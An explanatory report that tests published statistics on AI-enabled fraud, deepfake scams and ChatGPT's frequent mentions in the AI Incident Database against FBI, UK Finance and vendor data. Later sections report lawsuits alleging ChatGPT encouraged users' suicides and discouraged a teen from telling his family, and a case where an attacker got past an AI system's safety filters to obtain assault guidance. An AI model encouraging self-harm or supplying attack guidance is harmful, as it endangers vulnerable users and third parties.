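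In a finer breakdown of the same data, deepfake incidents averaged 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest rate in the whole period. At that rate, a full year would have about 158 incidents, close to the 179 Cybernews counted. Yet the excess risk for those months was close to its long-run average, because the exposure index had grown so much. Deepfake incidents may have become less frequent per tool in circulation even as their number reached a record, or the index may have grown faster than actual exposure. Abraham and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

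There are good reasons to doubt the index. A star shows that a programmer liked a project, and many people star programs they never run. The four programs the paper names all alter faces, so the index probably misses most of the growth in voice cloning. Scammers can also buy deepfakes from commercial services that have no stars.

The adjustment for media attention is uncertain too. In the model, a typical swing in search interest is associated with 88% more recorded incidents, a very large effect if real, but the data are too noisy to rule out chance (p = 0.12). Searches may also rise because deepfake crimes have become more common, in which case the adjustment would wrongly count part of a real increase as an effect of publicity.

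Three standard forecasting methods applied to the same series of incidents predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month for the following year. These forecasts range from a decline to continued growth, so the data don't reliably show which to expect.

Abraham and colleagues themselves conclude that such models are not enough. They tested their approach on self-driving cars, where California's compulsory collision reports give counts close to the truth. The monthly counts in the AI Incident Database barely correlated with the official ones (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). When they sorted each month into stages such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. This drop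 is clear in the official reports but doesn't appear in the database.

Abraham and colleagues propose to fix this by having experts interpret the numbers. Someone who knows the industry can work out from the entries when Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped. Those dates explain most changes in risk, since the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive. But the researchers interpreted the entries themselves and reported no trial with an independent panel, so their evidence that the model fails is stronger than their evidence that experts would succeed.

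Nobody has official reports on deepfakes to test either method against. The conclusion also depends on judgment, because the current period counts as "endemic mitigated" under the paper's six-stage scheme and "endemic unmitigated" under a simpler one. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had structurally reduced deepfake risk.

### How a blog post became a study

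On 2 February 2026 Atherton posted a roundup of the database's recent entries on its blog. In the first section, headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", Atherton described the repeated investment scams and called deepfakes the front end of "an industrial fraud stack".

Four days later The Guardian ran an article by Aisha Down headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues present this as a warning. The "study" was an informal blog post, and they take the fact that it was called a study as a sign of how much the public wants somebody to say how bad things are. One of these critics, Sean McGregor, belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database.

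Atherton's post was a reading of 108 entries by the editor who knows them best, and it was a sound basis for saying that the same scam keeps turning up in one country after another. It had no estimate of how many frauds take place, no comparison with other types of fraud and no correction for press attention. The phrase "default business model" goes further by implying that most fraudsters now work this way. To test that, a researcher would need a sample of fraudsters or frauds chosen without regard to whether AI was involved.

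Compare the Cloud stretched Cybernews's count of database entries in much the same way.

### Why people use the counts anyway

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, uses the database to verify particular incidents but rejects it as a measure of volume, because entries depend on what the editors select. Complaint records are another way to measure fraud, but they also have gaps.

Mengesha and colleagues take a more hopeful view, although their attempt to measure deepfake investment scams mostly failed. They tried to estimate how many US residents lose money to these scams each year. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 13 matching incidents for 2024 and 21 for 2025. It estimated that the 21 incidents had between 23 and 970,166 victims. The researchers thought that harm and exposure had both risen but couldn't establish which had risen faster, so they classed the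 trend as "unclassifiable". Their best guess was that exposure had grown faster, which would mean that the average encounter had become less likely to end in a loss.

They still see several uses for the counts. Unless the reports are wrong or the database holds duplicates, there were at least as many deepfake frauds in 2025 as the database records, and about a hundred is enough to show that the problem is real and widespread. The entries also describe how each scam worked and whom it hurt, which a national total doesn't.

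Another argument for using the count is the lack of alternatives. Mengesha and colleagues found that the few laws that require companies to report AI incidents are narrow. The European Union's rules apply to providers and some users of high-risk systems, and California's apply to a handful of leading developers. Neither would produce a public list of deepfake scams. About 90% of the 44 AI risk and safety professionals they surveyed said that better ways to identify and track AI incidents were needed. People who answer such a survey probably favor tracking more than most, but they have to make decisions until better tracking exists, and a biased count that they understand is more useful to them than no count.

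Comparisons over time are more reliable than single figures, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. Suppose a later count by the same rules found deepfakes in 90% of AI fraud cases. The measured odds would have roughly doubled, from 4.28 to 9, and so would the true odds, whatever the value of k, as long as it stayed constant. If k were 5, for example, the true share would have risen from 46% to 64%.

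The weak point is the assumption that k stays constant. Journalists may lose interest in fake celebrities, which would lower k and hide a real increase in deepfake fraud. Better tools for spotting AI-written text would also lower k, by bringing more phishing into the record. And k can change within a few months if the editors search one country's press more thoroughly, as Atherton did with Kosovo, even when fraud itself hasn't changed.

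## How much AI fraud appears in complaint and police records?

Americans who lose money to online fraud can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI had not tracked AI separately before, so these records can't show whether the problem is growing.

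The number of complaints that mentioned AI is about 170 times the 132 AI fraud cases that Cybernews found worldwide. These complaints accounted for 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the center received that year and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses. Most of the total losses, $17.7 billion, came from what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud.

The FBI uses a single label for every kind of AI, so its figures don't show how many of the 22,364 complaints involved a deepfake.

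### How a complaint gets the AI label

A complaint starts as an account that the victim submits on the center's website. Where appropriate, an analyst reviews it, adjusts the loss and assigns one crime type, such as investment fraud. The complaint can also get a "descriptor", but only after this step. One descriptor is "AI Related", which the FBI defines as information that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence".

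The label doesn't require anyone to examine a recording or establish that the criminals used AI, so it can miss fraud that used AI and include fraud that didn't. A victim who believes a person wrote a chatbot's love letters won't mention AI. Other complaints may mention AI only because the scammers talked about it. Some investment scams promise profits from an AI trading program, and one long-running group is called Quantum AI, so a victim could trigger the label just by naming the platform.

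Press coverage sometimes lost this distinction. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lost it in the headline, but its text correctly described complaints that "contained references to" AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* called the investment losses "confirmed" AI fraud, which the label can't support.

The FBI compared the $632 million lost in AI-related investment complaints with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concluded that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had used no AI.

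Business email compromise provides better evidence that victims fail to notice AI. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about it (0.5%) mentioned AI. The Columbia University researchers who studied malicious email estimated that language models wrote at least 14% of such attacks by April 2025. If the same share applied to the complaints, about 3,500 would have involved AI-written text, 26 times as many as the FBI recorded. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers studied attempted attacks and most complaints concern attacks that got further. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a count based on what victims mention will miss most AI-written text.

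### Where the $893 million went

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The table shows eight selected fraud and extortion categories, and the last column gives the AI-related share of all money lost to each type of crime.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
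| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

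The ranking fits the AI Incident Database, in which investment offers were also by far the most common type of fraud. AI-related investment complaints involved an average loss of about $145,000, compared with about $119,000 for investment complaints in general. People who have lost a great deal may write longer complaints and speculate more about how the scammers did it, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes scams more profitable.

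The investment figure also combines deepfakes with AI-written text. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations, and others who use fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives. Some scams may use both, such as when a fake video draws the victim into a chat group where a language model writes the messages. Cybernews would presumably have counted such a case as deepfake fraud, but the FBI's label doesn't show that a fake video was involved.

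Family emergency calls like the one to Sharon Brightwell fall under confidence and romance fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams. Even if scammers used AI in every case, that would be less than 1% of the AI-related losses. Voice clones of relatives get a lot of press attention despite their small share of recorded losses. However, many victims may never report a loss of a few thousand dollars.

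People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses from them. Their share of losses from all complaints was almost the same, at 37%. Older people therefore don't seem to account for a much larger share of losses in AI-related complaints than in other online crime.

The 26 crime types in the FBI's breakdown add up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million without a type. This is odd because an analyst can add the AI label only after choosing a crime type. The FBI's table for all complaints has a similar gap, with rows that fall about 240,000 short of the total. The untyped AI-related complaints involve relatively little money, so they hardly affect the dominance of investment fraud, but they make it harder to work out what share of AI-related complaints concern fraud.

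### Britain and other countries

UK Finance, the trade association for British banks and card companies, publishes the main British totals, which cover all payment fraud and don't count AI fraud separately. Criminals stole £1.28 billion ($1.72 billion) in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and confirmed cases rose 11% to a record 4.06 million, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026). Each case is a defrauded card or account (UK Finance, 2026), so one person can be counted several times.

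More than half the money was lost to unauthorized fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, where the criminal doesn't have to persuade the account holder to make a payment and so has less use for a deepfake. The other £576 million was lost to authorized push payment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reported that, within that category, investment cases rose 26% to 14,893 and romance fraud losses rose 23% to £39.2 million. But these categories are based on the story the scammer told, so a romance fraud that used stolen photographs is counted the same way as one that used fake videos.

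Ruth Ray, who directs economic crime work at UK Finance, told reporters that AI helps criminals write more sophisticated messages and quickly build websites for businesses that don't exist. Neither use requires a deepfake. The City of London Police also noted a growing use of AI in its first assessment of reports to Report Fraud, the service that takes fraud reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. That observation can't be compared with the 81% figure, which is a share of incidents.

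The machine-written summary of *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists both the British total of £1.28 billion and the FBI's $893 million as losses from AI fraud. A reader who believed it would conclude that Britain, with about a fifth of the population of the United States, loses almost twice as much to AI fraud.

Officials from China's Ministry of Public Security set out plans in July 2026 for new detection tools, wider regulation and legislation against AI-enabled crime, according to MLex's *China strengthens AI crime crackdown, deepens global telecom fraud fight* (2026). The plans are evidence that the ministry takes such crime seriously, but they don't show how much of it there is.

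### An estimate for deepfake investment scams

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on the FBI's figures when they tried to estimate how many US residents lose money each year after exposure to an online investment scam with a fake video, image or voice. They compared 2024 with 2025 and estimated harm and exposure separately, as they had for self-driving cars. The work appears in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, another version of their paper on incident monitoring.

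The method ranks evidence in four tiers. The best is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. The second is a combination of partial sources, and the third is expert judgment. In the fourth, even experts can't give a usable range, so the researchers abstain. For deepfake investment scams, they had to work somewhere between the second and third tiers.

They estimated harm in four steps:

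1. They took the matching entries in the AI Incident Database as a minimum.
2. They used the FBI's complaints about all investment fraud as a rough guide to the trend. These rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, and the losses from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion.
3. They noted that about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 concerned cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media.
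4. They adjusted for victims who never complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of consumer organization. Multiplying the cryptocurrency complaints by about 20 gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues concluded with low confidence that harm was increasing. They warned that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake.

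That warning matters a great deal for the 1.24 million figure, which would be right only if all the cryptocurrency scams used deepfakes. The same multiplication applied to the 4,356 investment complaints that mentioned AI gives about 87,000 victims, one fourteenth as many. That number could be too high, because some of those complaints would have involved only text, or too low, because other victims would have failed to notice a deepfake.

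The multiplier is doubtful too. The cryptocurrency complaints for 2025 involved losses of about $7.3 billion. If victims who did not complain lost as much on average as those who did, total losses would be about $146 billion. That is a third of INTERPOL's $442 billion estimate for all financial fraud worldwide, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams*. Probably either the victims who did not complain lost much less, or people who lose $100,000 are far more likely to complain than the surveys of ordinary consumer fraud imply.

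Exposure was even harder to estimate. The researchers relied on growth figures from security companies, including a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide from 2023 to 2024 and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centers from 2024 to 2025. They also noted that about 249 million US adults use the internet, barely changed since 2023. They judged, again with low confidence, that exposure was also rising.

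To combine the two trends, they divide the growth in harm by the growth in exposure:

change in harm per exposure = (harm in 2025 ÷ harm in 2024) ÷ (exposure in 2025 ÷ exposure in 2024)

Investment complaints grew by a factor of about 1.5. If exposure doubled, harm per exposure fell by a quarter (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75). If exposure grew by 20%, harm per exposure rose by a quarter (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Harm per exposure fell only if exposure grew by more than about 50%. The available data can't show whether it did, so the researchers called the trend unclassifiable.

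Their best guess is that exposure grew faster, which they think would suggest that people are learning to recognize these scams. But the success rate could also fall without anyone becoming more careful, if advertisements became cheaper to make and scammers showed them to many more people who were never likely to invest.

### A study of 167 cases

The academic study *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyzed individual frauds, as Cybernews did. According to its abstract, the study covers 167 documented cases of AI and deepfake fraud worldwide between 2019 and 2025. The researchers looked at changes over time, the choice of victims, financial losses and differences between countries.

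They interpreted the cases using the criminological theory that a crime is likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian gets in the way. A guardian can be a bank that delays a suspicious payment, or a law that makes scam advertisements harder to publish. Generative AI changes the first two conditions by giving offenders cheap tools and letting them reach more targets.

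The study found that cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became widely available. Fraudsters mostly targeted companies at first and later turned to individuals. Losses shifted in the same direction but more slowly. Companies lost most of the money early on, and individuals accounted for a growing share later.

The FBI's figures for 2025 are consistent with that shift. Business email compromise, which mainly hits companies, accounts for 3% of the AI-related losses in complaints, while investment scams account for 71%. But companies have reasons not to disclose fraud, and both sources include only cases that someone disclosed. Journalists may also have stopped covering company cases once they were no longer new.

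The study also concluded that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI fraud, and gave China as the example. Documented cases are weak evidence for this. A country may have few cases because regulation prevents fraud or because few frauds reach the international press, and these explanations are hard to tell apart with only 167 cases spread over seven years and many countries.

The sample can't confirm or refute the 81% either. It averages about 24 cases a year, while Cybernews found 132 in 2025 alone, so the researchers must have used a much narrower set of sources or stricter rules. If their search favored cases in which someone had identified a deepfake, as its title terms suggest, the search itself would produce a high deepfake share.

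### What fraudsters do with text

Fraudsters also use AI in ways that don't involve deepfakes. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, says that scammers used ChatGPT to create more convincing personas for online romance scams within weeks of its release in November 2022. The FBI also describes fraudsters using AI to create false profiles and chat scripts for romance scams, and to write emails that imitate a company's executives.

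AI companies have found similar uses when monitoring their own products. Mengesha and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Google on people who tried to use ChatGPT and Gemini for phishing and other manipulation. They mostly used the models to work faster, and the companies saw little new in their methods. Anthropic's records, which Verizon used in its 2026 report on data breaches, cover 793 actors who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Those techniques concern hacking, though, so the figure is little help in estimating how many of the 793 were fraudsters.

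False identities can combine text, images and sound. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes criminals who use AI to write false CVs and pass job interviews to get onto an organization's payroll and into its systems. The FBI reports signs of voice spoofing in such interviews, such as a cough that doesn't match the applicant's lip movements. It recorded $12.6 million in losses from employment scams that mentioned AI, but noted that the usual aim seems to be access to a company's network. A count of losses will therefore understate this kind of fraud.

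An experiment gives some reason to doubt that chatbots have transformed fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft. They split each crime into six stages, from planning to expansion, and asked two questions at each stage. The models refused or gave nothing usable in 88.5% of their responses.

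This result is compatible with widespread use of AI text. Mai and colleagues tested whether models would help plan and carry out a crime, and made no sophisticated attempts to get around the safeguards. A scammer who already knows the script may only need a friendly message in good English, and asking for one doesn't reveal a fraud.

The AI companies' reports are also biased. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can see misuse only on their own systems, and their best-known products are chatbots that mainly produce text. So their reports will tend to contain a lot of phishing and few cloned voices, which scammers often make with other companies' software. News reports probably have the opposite bias. Combining the two wouldn't cancel these biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

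### What the security companies' percentages measure

Companies that sell fraud protection publish much larger growth figures than the police do. Sumsub, which checks customers' identities for other businesses, recorded a 1,000% increase in deepfake incidents from 2022 to 2023, and a 1,740% increase in North America. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats these figures and attributes the rise to both greater use of deepfakes and better detection.

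Better detection and more checks can increase the number of deepfakes a company records, even if deepfakes are no more common. Suppose a company runs 1 million identity checks in one year and its software catches one deepfake in ten. The next year it runs 2 million checks and the software catches half. If deepfakes make up the same share of checks in both years, the company will record ten times as many, an increase of 900%.

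These checks also measure a different crime. A deepfake in an identity check is usually an attempt to fool a business, for example to open an account in someone else's name, while most of the scams in the AI Incident Database are attempts to persuade a person to pay. A rise in deepfakes also doesn't have to mean a rise in fraud. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), who work at Sumsub, reported that the volume of identity fraud was falling worldwide while the attacks became more complex.

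Forecasts are even less reliable. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of all phishing attacks would include a deepfake or synthetic voice by 2025. Of the 191,561 phishing complaints the FBI received that year, 803 (0.4%) mentioned AI. Assuming complaints are roughly typical of attacks, the forecast could be right only if victims missed more than 99% of the deepfakes.

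Some vendor figures come from the same news reports as the 81%. Surfshark, a VPN company in the same business group as Cybernews's publisher, combined the AI Incident Database with a collection by Resemble AI, which sells voice generation and deepfake detection, and included only incidents that the media had covered. Surfshark attributed $900 million to investment scams, or 57% of deepfake losses from 2017 to September 2025, which implies a total of about $1.6 billion. Its findings on the importance of fraud are therefore not independent evidence for Cybernews's.

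The 81% is the share of AI frauds that involved deepfakes. Other published percentages are lower, but they measure the share of deepfake incidents that involved fraud. Surfshark found that share to be 31%. Resemble AI's figure for early 2025 was 23%, behind non-consensual explicit content at 32%, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Deepfake Scams Surge*. The comparable Cybernews figure is 60% (107 of 179), about twice Surfshark's, so the choice of sources and rules clearly matters. Neither Surfshark's nor Resemble AI's figure covers AI frauds without a deepfake.

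### Whether any of this can test the 81%

None of these records can confirm or contradict the 81% figure, because none of them counts AI frauds with and without deepfakes by the same rules. The FBI comes closest, with thousands of complaints about AI-related fraud, but it would have to separate those that involved deepfakes from the rest.

It could do so without much work by taking a sample. If analysts picked 400 AI-related fraud complaints at random and noted whether each victim described a fake voice, image or video, they could estimate the deepfake share to within about five percentage points. The result would still depend on what victims had noticed, so it would probably miss a lot of AI-written text. But no journalist or database editor would have selected the cases. The further the share fell below 81%, say to 40%, the more it would suggest that press selection had distorted Cybernews's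 figure.

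## Why is ChatGPT named so often?

ChatGPT was named in 35 of the 346 incidents for 2025, more than three times as often as any other product that Cybernews reported. Few of these seem to involve deepfake fraud. Most appear to concern a conversation with the chatbot, a document it wrote or a legal dispute with its maker, OpenAI. Somebody in such cases usually knows which product was involved, but the victim of a cloned voice seldom knows which product was used to make it.

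### What the 35 mentions are

None of the outlets listed the 35 incidents, but the database's titles give a good idea of what those incidents involved. Six of the 108 titles that Atherton listed for November 2025 to January 2026 mention ChatGPT, and all six events date from 2025.

| Incident | What reportedly happened | ChatGPT's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1257 | An Argentine judge drafted a criminal ruling with ChatGPT | Writing tool |
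| 1259 | A 23-year-old Texan died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT | Alleged cause of harm |
| 1278 | A Munich court found that ChatGPT had reproduced protected song lyrics | Alleged copyright infringer |
| 1281 | People in Hyderabad, India, suffered harm after following medical advice from ChatGPT | Alleged cause of harm |
| 1299 | Bodycam footage contradicted a US immigration agent's ChatGPT-written account of using force | Writing tool |
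| 1360 | The acting head of a US cybersecurity agency uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT | Recipient of the data |

None of these is a fraud, and none involves a deepfake. The 26 titles in the same list that plainly describe fraud don't mention ChatGPT, Grok, Claude or Gemini. A full entry can name a product that its title leaves out, so some of the 35 may still be frauds.

It is also unclear what Cybernews counted as a mention. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page sorts incidents by whether ChatGPT was the developer, the deployer, an implicated system or a harmed party. Cybernews may have counted incidents in some or all of these categories, or searched the text of the entries. Each method would probably give a different total.

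### The death of Adam Raine

Voice&Data and TechRound both illustrated the harm from chatbots with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), he started using ChatGPT in late 2024 and allegedly began discussing suicidal thoughts with it in January. After his death, his family found thousands of chat logs.

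His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them. The transcripts reportedly show the chatbot responding with empathy, but also sometimes discouraging him from telling his family.

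The suit makes claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reported that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but allegedly chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. In an amended complaint, the parents added that OpenAI had twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before their son died.

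On the day the parents sued, OpenAI said in a blog post that it wanted to improve safeguards, for example by making it easier for users to reach emergency services. In November it argued in the lawsuit that Raine had misused the chatbot, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

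The lawsuit is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Superior Court's order (2026) lists the Raine case alongside suits from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. One court will handle the early stages because the cases raise similar questions, but coordination doesn't decide who is right. In May, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still described the plaintiffs' claims as allegations.

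More lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. The eight states coordinated their suits and used long identical passages, but filed them separately. A week like that could add one mention of ChatGPT to the database or many, depending on how the editors group the suits.

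Incident 1259 also came to light through a lawsuit. Zane Shamblin, the 23-year-old in Texas, died on 25 July 2025. His parents sued in November, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and lacked adequate safeguards for a crisis. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1259* (2025) has one report, from CNN. The Raine entry has at least eight, including a statement from OpenAI, but each entry counts as one incident.

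Lawsuits make a product more likely to be named. A family that sues has to identify the company, and the chat logs show which chatbot the person used. Reporters can then quote the complaint and ask the company to respond.

### A judge, nine songs and some government files

In other incidents, the complaint is mainly about the person who used ChatGPT. On 4 June 2025, Judge Carlos Rogelio Richeri in Esquel, Argentina, sentenced Raúl Amelio Payalef to two and a half years in prison for theft. Richeri had allegedly used ChatGPT to draft part of the ruling without disclosing it, and a phrase copied along with the text revealed it. A higher court annulled the conviction in October, and the province's top court opened an ethics investigation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* (2025). The editors list Payalef as a harmed party because the original ruling had violated his right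 to due process, even though the annulment helped him.

The German copyright case is about how OpenAI built its models. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine songs and that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by reproducing them. It ordered OpenAI to pay damages. OpenAI disputed the ruling, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at a higher court in Munich.

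The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1278* shows how a category can misrepresent such a case. MIT's language-model pipeline classified this dispute over song lyrics under privacy and security, in a subcategory for leaks of sensitive information. Millions of people have heard the lyrics, so they are hardly sensitive, and a reader who knew only the label would misunderstand the dispute.

Incident 1360 concerns a leak to ChatGPT. In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The uploads set off several automated security warnings, according to Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026). The risk came from giving government documents to an outside company, and ChatGPT doesn't seem to have malfunctioned.

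Cybernews can't have counted this incident among the 35, because outlets had already published its figures by the time Politico reported the incident. In a letter to Gottumukkala, US senator Grassley (2026) dated Politico's report to 27 January 2026.

A much more serious case from 2025 is also missing from the 35. On 17 April, a shooting at Florida State University killed two people. In 2026, victims' families and attorneys alleged that the accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, had discussed mass shootings and firearms with ChatGPT beforehand, and that OpenAI had failed to flag the exchanges. OpenAI denied responsibility. The editors numbered the case 1487, which places its entry in mid-2026, and it has 47 reports attached.

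### Where ChatGPT does appear in fraud

A few fraud entries do mention ChatGPT. In Incident 1038, scammers posed as students at California's community colleges to collect financial aid. They reportedly used AI tools, including ChatGPT, to write answers that got them through identity checks. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI developers* page gives an estimate that 34% of all applications to the colleges were fraudulent, whether or not the applicants used AI.

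In Incident 948, from February 2025, criminals sent emails that imitated renewal notices for a paid ChatGPT subscription and directed people to fake OpenAI login pages. They allegedly wrote the emails with a different product, FraudGPT. The editors list ChatGPT among the harmed parties, but in a simple tally of product names, this incident would count the same as the Raine case.

Both incidents are dated 2025, and neither description mentions a fake voice, image or video, so they could be among the 25 fraud cases that Cybernews classed as having no deepfake.

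Incident 1118 comes closer to deepfake fraud. North Korean workers reportedly used false identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, with AI-written CVs, altered profile photos and software that changed their faces. The database lists ChatGPT among the implicated systems. But the incident is dated 1 January 2021, so Cybernews would have included it only if it counted incidents by the date they were entered in the database. There is also no mention in the description of ChatGPT altering anyone's face, and the CVs and interview answers are a more obvious use for a chatbot.

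### Why nobody names the scammers' tools

Sharon Brightwell heard a voice on the phone, and George Hendricks saw a video on WhatsApp. Neither could tell which program had made it. A scammer has no reason to reveal the program, and police who never identify a suspect can't search a computer for it. News reports also tend to leave out the tool's name, as TechRound noted.

More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. The share without a named tool must be higher, because an entry can name a company that had nothing to do with making the fake. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, "Meta gets implicated", but nobody reports which tools the scammers used. The entry then names Meta because it ran the advertisement.

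Some companies can recognize their own products' output. ElevenLabs, which sells voice generation software, offers a tool that it says can detect whether its technology produced a recording. But someone first has to save the recording and guess which company to ask, and a negative result would rule out only one product.

The reports seldom name the program used to make a deepfake, and the missing names could change which tool ranks first. If a single voice-cloning or face-swapping program had produced the fakes in 36 of the 107 deepfake fraud cases, about a third, it would have appeared in more incidents than ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether one did, so ChatGPT's first place is weak evidence of which tools fraudsters prefer.

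### Mentions per user

Grok, Claude and Gemini had 11 mentions each, and ChatGPT had 3.2 times as many. CIOL attributed the gap mainly to reach, since a tool that millions of people use every day has more chances to be involved in something harmful. User numbers give a rough test of that explanation.

ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025 and about 60% of the web traffic to the main AI chatbots, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If users are divided in the same way as traffic, the other chatbots, including Grok, Claude and Gemini, had about 570 million weekly users between them.

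| | ChatGPT | Grok, Claude and Gemini together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions in 2025 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of web traffic | About 60% | At most 40% |
| Weekly users | About 850 million | At most about 570 million |
| Mentions per 100 million weekly users | 4.1 | At least 5.8 |

On these figures, the other three chatbots together had at least 40% more mentions per user than ChatGPT. ChatGPT has enough users to explain why it comes first in the raw count.

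Popularity explains the rest of the ranking less well. Gemini had the second-largest share of traffic, but it had 11 mentions, the same number as Grok and Claude. Something besides the number of users must affect how often a chatbot gets into the database, perhaps what people use it for or how closely journalists watch the company.

ChatGPT is not necessarily the safest of the four. Web traffic doesn't count people who use a chatbot inside another product, such as Gemini in Google's search engine. If Grok, Claude and Gemini had more than about 800 million weekly users combined, ChatGPT would have the higher rate. ChatGPT's rate also depends on the month used for its user count. It had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025, and using the midpoint between that and the December figure would raise its rate from 4.1 to 6.1. A fair comparison would need figures for the same months and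 the same kinds of use for every product, and few companies publish them.

The counts for the smaller three are also low. Four more entries about Gemini would raise its rate by more than a third, and the editors often add that many entries on one theme in a few months.

A mention also doesn't mean that the product caused harm. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page includes Incident 1356, in which a browser extension allegedly intercepted private conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other chatbots. A count of names would add one mention for each of these four, even though it was the extension that allegedly caused the harm. The entry may have been added too late for Cybernews to include, since its number suggests that the editors created it in the second half of January 2026.

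The incidents vary even more in severity. In late December 2025, an update to Grok let people make sexualized images of real women and children. Booth cited an estimate of 6,700 images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and its developer, xAI, later restricted the feature. The database covers the main events in Incident 1329, which counts as one mention of Grok, just as the Argentine ruling counts as one mention of ChatGPT. A ranking by the number of people harmed could be very different.

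### The 37 violent or unsafe cases

Cybernews classed 37 incidents, or 11% of the year's total, as violent or unsafe content. It called this the most severe category, and Voice&Data wrote that it included cases linked to self-harm and violent crime. The Raine case is the best-known example. Another may be Incident 1296, in which an attacker in Denmark reportedly got around an AI system's safety filters to obtain guidance for an assault, which the victim survived.

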